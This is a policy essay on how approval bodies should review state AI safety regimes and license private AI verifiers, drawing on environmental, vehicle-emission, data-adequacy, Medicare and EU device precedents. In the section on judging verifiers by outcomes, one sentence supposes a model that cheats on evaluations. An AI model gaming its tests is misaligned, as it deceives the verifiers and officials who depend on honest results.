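### Nine criteria for water permits

The leading American case on closed lists is the Supreme Court's *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007). Under the Clean Water Act, EPA "shall approve" a state's permit programme unless the state lacks adequate authority for any of nine tasks, such as inspecting facilities, holding public hearings and penalising violations. Arizona applied in February 2002, when 44 other states already ran approved programmes. Nobody disputed that it met all nine criteria.

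The difficulty came from another statute, the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 requires federal agencies to consult federal wildlife officials and "insure" that their actions are not likely to jeopardise an endangered species. States have no such duty, so once Arizona took over the permits, nobody would have to consult about them. The regional office of the Fish and Wildlife Service feared that Arizona would issue more permits, leading to more building that would harm the habitat of the cactus ferruginous pygmy-owl and the Pima pineapple cactus. EPA considered this chain of events too uncertain, and believed it had no power to refuse Arizona on such grounds anyway. The Service's national office found no jeopardy, and EPA approved the programme.

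Environmental groups sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the approval because it thought EPA had to protect endangered species when deciding whether to approve. This in effect added a tenth criterion, and the Supreme Court reversed the ruling five to four.

Justice Alito's majority opinion treated the nine criteria as "a ceiling as well as a floor". Congress could have changed the list when it passed the Endangered Species Act, a year after the Clean Water Act, but courts do not assume that a new law repeals part of an old one unless Congress clearly meant it to. Read literally, section 7 of the Endangered Species Act would also add an unwritten condition to every federal statute that orders an agency to act. The majority therefore accepted a regulation that applies section 7 only where a federal agency has discretion. EPA had no discretion because it could not refuse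 a state that met the criteria.

The environmental groups replied that EPA uses judgment in deciding whether a state has met the listed criteria. The majority agreed, but held that this judgment does not include the power to add a separate criterion.

Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, saw "a problem of conflicting 'shalls'" and thought the Court had to give effect to both commands. He relied on a 1978 case in which the Court had stopped a nearly finished dam to save the snail darter, a small fish, and had held that section 7 "admits of no exception". He suggested that EPA could have approved Arizona on condition that the state accept extra federal oversight. The majority answered that such a condition would change the list just as a refusal would. The majority has the better argument on this point, because an agency that may attach any condition it likes can, in practice,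 add whatever it likes to the list.

The dissenters' concern about the owl is harder to dismiss, because the approval itself ended the federal consultation. Chen (2007) argues in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* that the Court was wrong to let EPA disregard the loss of consultation. However, EPA kept the power to object to individual permits, and the majority left open whether section 7 applies when EPA uses that power.

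Part of the majority's reasoning is now weaker because the majority deferred to the wildlife agencies' reading of the statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, as National Law Review's *FWS, NMFS Rescind Longstanding ‘Harm’ Regulatory Definition* (2026) explains. But the Court also said then that it was not reopening earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, and the argument about unintended repeals did not depend on deference.

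### Florida's wetlands programme

States can also take over federal permits for dredging and filling wetlands. The Clean Water Act again provides that EPA "shall approve" a qualifying state, and EPA had considered consultation about endangered species inappropriate for these applications. Florida wanted the consultation anyway because it could produce a blanket exemption from liability for builders and miners who had a state permit and incidentally harmed protected animals. They would then not need a separate federal permit, which could take years to get. Florida expected about 10% of its permits to need this exemption. EPA changed its position and consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service.

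In November 2020 the Service found that Florida's programme would not jeopardise any species. It did not analyse the effects on each species or estimate how many animals the projects would harm, because it could not know which permits Florida would issue. It relied on a future process in which Florida would judge each project and the Service could comment. EPA approved the programme the next month.

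In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zeldin* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a lower court's decision striking down EPA's approval. Judge Pan compared the arrangement to a trucking company owner getting his trucks registered by promising to do the safety inspections himself. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*, all three judges found the exemption from liability unlawful, and two of them also rejected the no-jeopardy finding and agreed to cancel the approval.

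The D.C. Circuit noted that EPA may never have needed to consult, because the words "shall approve" arguably left it no discretion, as in *Home Builders*. No party had made that argument, so the judges did not decide it, and the case does not settle whether the list for wetlands is closed. It does establish that an agency that brings an outside matter into a review can't rely on somebody else's inadequate examination of it.

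The mistake had serious consequences because the courts found it late. By the time the lower court ruled in February 2024, Florida had run the programme for three years. It had processed more than 8,700 applications and issued more than 600 individual permits, according to Phillips and Sliger (2026) in *The Battle Over Wetlands Permitting Authority Continues in Florida*. Federal officials have since taken the permitting back.

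Florida and the federal agencies asked for a rehearing in August 2026, pointing out that another appeals court had accepted a similar process in 2018. Florida Specifier's *Federal Government Seeks Review in Florida Section 404 Case* reports the government's argument that few states could ever take over permitting if federal agencies had to predict the effects of every future permit. The worry is reasonable, since any approval covers decisions that nobody has made yet. But the Service could have used its records of earlier Florida projects to set a limit on total harm, and required a new federal review if the state exceeded it, without forecasting the effects of each permit.

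In October the D.C. Circuit refused the federal government's request for the full court to rehear the case, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Ruling Blocking Fla. Wetlands Permits* (2026). The deadline for asking the Supreme Court to take the case is 90 days after the refusal, which would be about early January 2027.

### Three grounds for refusing California

California's vehicle-emission waiver is a review with very few permitted grounds for refusal. Under section 209 of the Clean Air Act, California first determines that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. EPA must then waive federal preemption unless it finds one of three things:

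- California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it had no reasonable basis.
- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with a federal requirement to give manufacturers enough time to develop the technology, with consideration of the cost.

Courts have kept other subjects out of approval reviews. In a 1979 case, an association of parts manufacturers challenged a California rule that limited the maintenance carmakers could tell owners to do, arguing that EPA should have considered the rule's effects on free speech and competition. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It regarded a waiver proceeding as a poor place to resolve constitutional claims, which the manufacturers could take to court.

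The short list of grounds has not made EPA's decisions predictable, because the second ground is vague. EPA has usually asked whether California needs its own vehicle programme at all, which the state's smog has made easy to show. In 2008 EPA instead asked whether California needed the particular standards under review, which limited greenhouse gases, and it refused the waiver because climate change affects the whole country. It granted the waiver in 2009 under a new president, partly withdrew a later one in 2019, and restored that one in 2022. The 2019 decision also relied on a separate fuel-economy law, which EPA in 2022 considered outside the three grounds.

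#### What Congress did in 2025

The three grounds do not bind Congress. In 2025 it passed three resolutions cancelling approvals for California's vehicle rules. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) describes the best known rule, which required electric vehicles to make up 35% of new cars sold in 2026 and 100% in 2035. The other rules covered trucks and heavy-duty engines.

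Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate overturn recent agency rules by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. For decades EPA had noted in its California decisions that a waiver is "not a rule", according to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*. The Senate parliamentarian also advised that the Act did not cover waivers, but the Senate went ahead.

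California and ten other states sued on 12 June 2025, the day President Trump signed the resolutions (the Climate Litigation Database lists the filings). Judge Haywood Gilliam later heard the federal government's motion to dismiss. California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reports that he saw "some irregularity" in the process but suggested that California's argument was legally untested. He does not appear to have ruled yet.

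In June 2026 EPA reclassified four more waivers as rules, including one from 2009, and sent them to Congress. California sued again, and in September Judge Beryl Howell granted a preliminary injunction, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026). The ruling requires EPA to withdraw or correct the reclassifications, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Federal court blocks Trump EPA’s attack on state clean vehicle standards*. EPA said it was considering an appeal.

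If a later administration can relabel an approval as a rule, Congress can cancel it by simple majority without finding any fault in the state's regime. An AI statute should therefore specify whether the Congressional Review Act applies to approvals. Congress could still change that statute, but it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Surveillance and the EU's data-adequacy decisions

The European Union takes nearly the opposite approach to personal data. Its General Data Protection Regulation requires the European Commission to consider certain matters "in particular" when it judges a foreign country's protection, so it may consider others too. The listed matters include the country's privacy rules and regulator, as well as its respect for human rights and its government's access to personal data.

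To pass the equivalence test, a country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, adopted this version of the test in 2015.

The 2015 case began when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The Commission had approved such transfers in 2000 for companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbor. The promises bound the companies but not the US government, and American security law took priority over them, so a company could still have to give its customers' data to an intelligence agency. The court struck down the approval in *Schrems I* because the Commission had not found that American law limited this surveillance or gave Europeans an effective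 remedy.

The Commission tried again in 2016 with the Privacy Shield framework. This time it examined surveillance and accepted American assurances, including a new ombudsperson for complaints. In *Schrems II* (2020), the court found that American law still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary. Europeans could not enforce their rights in court, and the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to intelligence agencies. The ruling immediately ended the legal basis that more than 5,000 companies relied on for transfers.

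Critics call this a double standard, and they are partly right. The EU leaves national security largely to its member states, so the Commission has less say over French surveillance than it claimed over American surveillance. But Europeans could challenge their own governments in court, and they had no comparable remedy in the United States. The Commission also could not honestly certify that data was protected without considering the people most able to take it.

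#### The present US decision

The Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It relies on a 2022 executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and on a new Data Protection Review Court that can issue binding orders to intelligence agencies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025.

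The General Court judged American law as it stood in 2023. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog that reviews the new safeguards under the framework. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress's approval.

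Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge* listed no outcome as of August 2026, so the framework appears to remain in force while the appeal continues.

### When an outside matter must come in

The data review had to cover surveillance because surveillance could defeat the protection that the Commission was certifying, and because no other European authority would examine it before the data left. An approval body should consider an outside matter only when both conditions hold.

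The test gives sensible results in the American cases. Limits on carmakers' speech did not make California's air dirtier, and courts could deal with them. Harm to an owl's habitat did not make Arizona's water permits less effective at controlling pollution, so it fails the first condition. The test does not solve the dissenters' problem, though, because the approval itself removed a safeguard for the owl. Legislators should address such losses in the statute by naming who takes over the safeguard.

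The first condition needs a limit because almost anything, such as a recession that reduces State A's budget, could eventually weaken a regime. Reviewers should look for an existing rule, power or relationship that would let somebody bypass the regime, and should not make general predictions about the economy or politics. Under the second condition, another authority counts only if it will look at the right question in time and can act on the answer. In Florida, the Service was responsible for examining harm to wildlife but left most of that work to the state.

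| Matter | Could it defeat State A's protection? | Who else examines it? | Place in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's release | Not by itself | State A's office | Only as part of a sample of the office's work |
| National security | Yes, if officials can exempt a developer | Security agencies, for other purposes | Only the exemption |
| Competition | Rarely | Antitrust officials and courts | Normally none |
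| Privacy | Yes, if it keeps incident records from the office | Privacy regulators, for other purposes | Only the office's access |
| Civil rights | Not if the regime covers only catastrophic risk | Civil rights agencies and courts | None, unless the standard covers discrimination |
| Constitutional challenges | Yes, if a court blocks the law | Courts | None until a court rules |

State A's office is responsible for ruling on individual releases, so any federal power to stop a model in an emergency should be separate from the approval.

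National security exemptions are the closest match to the *Schrems* cases. Suppose a country asks an international body for a certificate, and its law lets the defence minister exempt any developer from testing without giving reasons. The country's own security agencies might review how the minister uses this power, but they would check whether it helps the country, not whether it endangers foreigners. The international reviewers should therefore ask who can grant an exemption, how long it lasts, and whether anyone independent must agree to it, which they can do without seeing a military model. If the country refuses to answer, the certificate should explicitly exclude exempted developers.

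Competition is normally outside an approval review, even when a regime is expensive, because a costly test can still be a good one. An exception would be if one of the six developers bought the contractor that tests its rivals' models. Antitrust officials would look at prices and market power, and might approve the purchase without considering whether the contractor would still report its new owner's faults.

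After a serious incident, State A's office may need the conversations in which users got dangerous help from a model, but the state's privacy law could stop the developer from handing them over. The office then couldn't find out what happened, though a privacy regulator would be satisfied as long as nobody disclosed the conversations. The approval body should check that the law lets the office see them under suitable protection, and should not review the rest of the privacy law.

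Whether reviewers should examine civil rights protections depends on the standard Congress sets. If Congress adopted the baseline Hung suggests, which includes nondiscrimination, reviewers would have to examine how State A tests for discrimination. Under a statute limited to catastrophic risk, a biased hiring tool would remain a matter for civil rights agencies. This would not make discrimination less important, but a body that hires experts in biological weapons is unlikely to be good at judging it.

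A developer might argue in court that State A's duty to publish a safety framework compels speech, or that the law burdens interstate commerce. The approval body should not wait for the case to end, because otherwise any developer could block an approval by suing. But if a court suspends State A's power to test models, the state loses the legal authority on which the approval depends. State A should have to report such a ruling within days, so federal testers can take over.

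### A governor's power to suspend the regime

Suppose State A's law lets the governor suspend any part of the regime for up to 180 days, and renew the suspension, whenever this serves "the economic welfare of the state". During a single suspension, about 12 of the year's 24 releases could reach the public without the office being able to test or stop them.

The governor could defend the clause as a policy choice that belongs to the state. Many states let governors suspend regulatory laws in an emergency, and State A's governor might have a good reason to do so. If thieves broke into the office's computers, for example, it would make sense to stop developers from sending it more secrets. The governor has also never used the clause, so refusing approval over it might look like punishing State A for something that hasn't happened.

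But the clause can defeat the whole regime, and probably nobody else would examine its use in time. The developers would have little reason to sue over a suspension that relieved them of duties, and residents might struggle to prove in court that it had harmed them. The legislature could repeal the clause, but perhaps only after the releases. Federal testers work alongside State A's own and provide some protection while the state has only initial approval, but they would leave after final approval.

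Reviewers don't have to predict whether a governor would abuse the power. They could ask the legislature to delete the clause, or to limit it to real emergencies and a maximum of 30 days. The least intrusive solution would be a rule that automatically restores federal oversight when a suspension begins and bars model releases until the federal testers are ready. Another authority would then examine the models, so the second condition would no longer hold and reviewers could leave the clause to State A.

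Under a closed list like the one in *Home Builders*, reviewers might not be able to demand any of this. They could argue that an office lacks "adequate authority" if a governor can remove it at will, but State A would reply that they were adding a criterion. Congress could avoid the dispute by including a criterion that no official may suspend the regime unless another overseer takes over. State A's attorney general should then have to identify every power to suspend it, including those in the state's general emergency laws, which a reviewer who read only the AI statute would miss.

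## Approving private verifiers of AI systems

When a government licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI developers, the government is the approval body and the IVO is the applicant. If State A licensed IVOs and also sought federal approval for its AI safety regime, federal reviewers would have to judge how well the state chooses and monitors its verifiers.

### What changes when the applicant has no public powers

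An independent verification organization (IVO) can't fine a developer or halt a release, and its income usually comes from the companies it checks. Reviewers still need to examine most of what they would examine in a state, but they have to look for it in different places.

| Element | Where to look in a state | Where to look in an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the standard | The state's laws | The IVO's plan for assessing developers |
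| Legal authority | The overseer's own powers | The developer's legal duty to give access, and the IVO's contracts |
| Institutional capability | Staff, budget, equipment | The same, plus owners, clients and other business |
| Enforcement | Orders and penalties | Referrals, and what officials do with them |
| Methodology | The office's tests and thresholds | The IVO's tests, and who sets the thresholds |

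Enforcement changes most, because one body finds the problem and another has to act on it. An IVO could discover that a model helps with biological weapons and report it the same day, but the developer could still release the model if nobody in State A's office read the report. Reviewers should trace several reports from the IVO to the office and check what officials did about them.

Contracts matter more for private verifiers than for a public office. A statute should bar developers from holding a veto over a licensed verifier's report, like the one OpenAI held over METR's.

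Independence is also harder to secure. Suppose State A's six developers each pay $2 million a year for verification, and three IVOs share the work equally. Each IVO has two clients and would lose half its revenue if one left over an unwelcome report. An accounting firm with 200 clients can more easily afford to lose one.

### What states have enacted

Illinois requires developers to obtain audits, but no one there approves the auditors. California approves verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe these and several other laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

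California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. Its Government Operations Agency will designate organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. Organisations that want to act as independent verification organisations (IVOs) need this designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration shows the state who is working as an auditor, but it is weak evidence of competence.

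SB 813 is voluntary for developers, so they need a reason to pay for verification. Connecticut's pilot programme, which can approve up to five IVOs, offers one by giving verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This could attract customers, but a developer that mainly wants help in court will get as much from a lenient verifier as from a strict one.

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of AI developers from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues find that the law names no authority to designate them. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether its own auditor qualifies. An approval body reviewing Illinois's regime would have to ask who could overrule that judgment before a bad audit did harm.

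### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This federal proposal combined required audits with licensed auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the audit requirement covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

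These developers would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a licensed IVO to audit them every six months. The IVO would have checked whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also have ordered extra audits. IVOs could have referred violations to the US Attorney General and state attorneys general, and would have had to do so when a matter involved imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day.

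CAISI would license the IVOs and could revoke a licence for material failures of independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance. According to the section-by-section summary on Obernolte's website, the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, let it charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and allowed it to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. These provisions address the risk that an approval body will know less than its applicants.

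#### Preemption and the three-year limit

The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper notes that the draft defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. States could still have regulated how people use AI and kept general laws on matters such as consumer protection, but State A would have lost its power to test unreleased models.

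Preemption and the sections on transparency and audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An IVO that started on the first day could complete only six half-yearly audits of a developer, and in practice it would complete fewer because CAISI would need time to license it. If Congress let everything lapse, State A could regulate development again just as the federal audits stopped, but its office would probably have lost its testing staff after three years without work for them.

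Opponents focused on preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor under state law into a federal ceiling. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, was still attacking preemption in December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel Keith covered.

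#### Status in December 2026

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft's sponsors divided it into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The audit provisions went into the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, in part, to the Science Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. As of early December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

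Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan's revisions of 19 November would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

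### The licensing criteria in the successor bill

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed American criteria for approving an AI verifier. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would need to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. A lower tier, starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, would need a yearly compliance audit by an unlicensed independent third party. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would issue the licences.

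The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires an applicant to submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work

The Under Secretary could license the applicant after finding that it has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.

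The second finding is too demanding. An IVO can report a weakness and recommend a correction, but it can't make a developer accept the recommendation, so no plan can ensure that models are safe. The Under Secretary would have to either refuse every applicant or treat the finding as a formality. Drafters could instead require that the plan be likely to detect serious weaknesses and report them in time.

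The bill also lists six grounds that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence.
4. Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
5. New technology makes its methods obsolete.
6. It fails to meet its other obligations under the section on verification.

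Under the fourth ground, an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer refused to make that correction. This is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to report every weakness they can think of. Officials who receive a list of 90 weaknesses may overlook the two that matter, so they should ask IVOs to rank what they find.

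The bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that acted consistently with its obligations and the regulations could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, few firms would verify a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But with this shield, IVOs would be disciplined mainly by the threat of losing their licence, so that threat has to be credible.

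### What a finding should cover

Under the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this test, an unelected IVO would have to decide how much medical research or economic growth justifies a given chance of mass death.

Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need an independent check, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. IVOs would apply those criteria but would not decide which risks deserve regulation. Ohio's HB 628, a bill introduced in December 2025, would instead let each IVO choose the risks it assesses. A developer worried about one danger could then hire an IVO that doesn't assess it.

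They also argue that each evaluation needs a defined scope. The record should list the system's version, permitted uses, users, connected tools and safeguards, along with anything the evaluators left out. A favourable finding applies only to that service, not to the developer, its brand or its other models. If the developer updates the model, the IVO has to reassess the finding. A hospital would therefore learn that a particular version is safe for summarising patient notes under a doctor's supervision, but could not assume it is safe for choosing doses.

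This rule prevents much of the confusion that comes from relying on a result without its method, but it requires a lot of labor. If each of State A's 24 yearly releases ran in ten services that needed separate findings, and each finding took eight person-weeks, verifiers would need about 42 testers. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce that number by excluding low-risk uses, such as drafting emails.

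The boundary is poorly suited to some dangers. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can run the model outside every service that an IVO examined. For theft, weapons and loss of control, State A would need findings about the service and about the model itself, both with and without its safeguards.

A verifier should also be able to report that it has insufficient evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a valid result when it is well supported, so that a developer can't improve its outcome by withholding information. Disputes about access would go to an arbitration authority with the final say. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to describe limits on its access, but this won't protect anyone if officials treat the report as a pass.

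### Medicare's checks on hospital accreditors

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has used private verifiers since the 1960s. It pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety conditions. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it, or it can pay an accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), such as the Joint Commission. If the hospital passes the accreditor's survey, CMS treats it as meeting the conditions.

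Before approving an accreditor, CMS compares its standards with Medicare's and examines its survey methods, staff and finances. Approval lasts up to six years. To see how well accreditors do the work, CMS has had state agencies survey a sample of hospitals again, normally within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. It publishes a disparity rate for the serious problems that accreditors miss:

Disparity rate = hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious problem that the state found ÷ all hospitals surveyed again

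The regulations count a miss only if it is reasonable to conclude that the problem existed when the accreditor visited. In their example, state agencies survey 200 facilities and find serious problems at 60. The accreditor finds comparable problems at 22 of those 60, so it misses 38, and its disparity rate is 38/200, or 19%.

The accreditor missed 38 of the 60 bad facilities, or 63%. The rate is 19% because it divides those 38 by all 200 facilities, so it also depends on how many facilities have problems. If only 20 of the 200 had been bad and the accreditor had missed all of them, its rate would have been 10%. An accreditor that finds no problems could therefore score better than one that finds a third of them.

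The difference was large in practice. In 2004, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. State agencies found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed the deficiencies at 123 of the 157. Those 123 were 25% of all the hospitals in the sample but 78% of the hospitals with serious deficiencies. CMS's later figures for hospitals, which use the first method, were close to 40% in some years of the 2010s.

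Neither percentage measures harm to patients. State inspectors miss things too, hospitals may change between visits, and many of the serious deficiencies concern the building, such as its fire protection. Lam and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2018) found that, for common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that state agencies had inspected, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accreditors do miss deficiencies, but on this evidence patients are no more likely to die at the hospitals they inspect than at those the states inspect.

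An AI approval body should publish both percentages and the number of retests they are based on. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, but it does not require regular sampling. Licensed IVOs would do these extra assessments, so rivals would judge one another's work. Government testers should repeat at least some of the assessments themselves.

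An AI statute should not name a verifier, as the Medicare statute once did. For decades, that statute itself gave the Joint Commission's hospital accreditation its official status, so CMS could not withdraw that status even if the results were poor. Congress ended this privilege in 2008.

### Notified bodies in the EU

The European Union relies on private verifiers for many risky products, including most implants. The manufacturer chooses a notified body, usually a company, and pays it to assess the product or the factory's quality system. National authorities designate and monitor these bodies. A certificate from any notified body lets the manufacturer sell throughout the EU, so a manufacturer can avoid a strict body in one country by applying to a more lenient one in another.

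In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one its makers had withdrawn as dangerous, and found a notified body willing to approve it. The case doesn't show how many notified bodies were lenient, but a manufacturer needs approval from only one.

Strict bodies can fail as well. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was certifying its quality system. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after the company had sold implants to women in many countries. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test the implants, but did require them to act if they had evidence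 of a problem.

The EU tightened its rules on medical devices that same year. Experts from other countries and the European Commission now join the national authority in assessing an applicant, and notified bodies must make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. The joint assessment makes it harder for a lenient country to approve a weak body for the whole EU.

But every notified body had to qualify again, and too few had done so when the rules took effect in 2021. Manufacturers had to wait, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices, in some cases to the end of 2028. A demanding review of AI verifiers could cause similar delays, especially since most people who can test frontier models already have jobs. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until up to a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets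 its licence.

### Outcomes or procedure

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Government would set the desired outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Under this approach, the approval body should judge an independent verification organization (IVO) mainly by the outcomes of the systems it oversees.

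The nonprofit Fathom developed the IVO model along similar lines. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without writing a test method into law, and for letting the government revoke an IVO's licence if its work fails in practice. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that rules fixed in law can't keep up with the technology.

Kalkar and colleagues put more weight on competence, independence and procedure. They want the designating body to check evaluators' skills, perhaps through proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take, and each IVO to record its plan before testing begins. Fathom promotes the model and several of Kalkar's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so neither group has much reason to argue that governments should do the testing themselves.

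The case for judging verifiers by outcomes is strongest where harm is frequent. If an independent verification organization (IVO) oversees software that screens a million job applicants a year, the approval body can count wrongful rejections and compare IVOs on that basis. An IVO with excellent paperwork and poor results would quickly stand out, as countries with good laws and weak enforcement do in the Financial Action Task Force's evaluations.

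Catastrophes are too rare for an IVO's record to show whether it is careless before one happens. Suppose three IVOs split State A's 24 releases evenly, and each release that a careless IVO approves carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten times the risk for a careful one. The careless IVO would still have a clean record in 92% of years, compared with 99% for the careful one.

An approval body that judges IVOs by outcomes must still judge test methods. Advocates of this approach can reasonably point to events that come before a catastrophe and happen more often, such as retests, near misses, successful attacks on safeguards and incidents after release. But these measures depend on test methods and scoring rules that evaluators already dispute. For example, the approval body would have to decide how to count a model that cheats before it could say which IVO had missed a danger.

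A new IVO has no results yet, so the licensing body can judge it only on its staff, independence, access and plan. At renewal, the share of serious problems it missed in retests should count for more than the quality of its documents. The FRONTIER Act follows roughly this order, but it should require a review of an IVO's results without waiting for a model to fail in use.

### Capture and verifier-shopping

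Critics of private verification worry mainly that developers will control it. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and many of them work for developers as staff or contractors. Kalkar and colleagues cite research warning of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Even honest evaluators with no financial conflict could then fail to look for a danger that nobody they know takes seriously.

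In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. This should give evaluators better information than they would get as visitors. It also lets each developer choose its evaluators, and disputes have already begun over what evaluators may publish.

Verifier-shopping can occur even if every evaluator reports honestly. If developers choose among several licensed IVOs, the one that takes longest and finds the most problems will tend to lose business. Advocates of a market can reply that a licence sets a minimum standard, that a developer's insurers and customers may prefer a respected verifier, and that IVOs want to keep their licences. This reply holds only if the government detects poor work. Official status alone does not ensure rigour, since the notified body that was willing to approve the fake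 hip was also officially designated.

There is better evidence for changing who chooses and pays verifiers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues published a trial of 473 factories in 2013. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

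The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's dangerous capabilities. But the result suggests that auditors who skew their reports are responding to incentives and can do better work under different ones. Kalkar and colleagues likewise propose a fund that separates payment from evaluation, with a reserve to pay for a second opinion when a company disputes a finding.

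State A could collect $2 million a year from each developer and assign its three IVOs at random, changing the assignments every two years. Each new IVO would spend some weeks learning the developer's systems, and the state would have to exclude any IVO that had recently advised the developer. Those drawbacks are modest compared with the benefit of no longer letting developers choose their own IVOs.

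Revoking a licence would be harder. If retests led State A to withdraw one of the three licences, the other two IVOs would each have to verify 12 releases a year instead of 8. If they had no spare testers, the state would have to either leave releases unverified or keep a verifier it knew to be poor. Reviewers should ask about spare capacity before they approve State A's regime, because the IVOs will soon learn whether the state can do without one of them.
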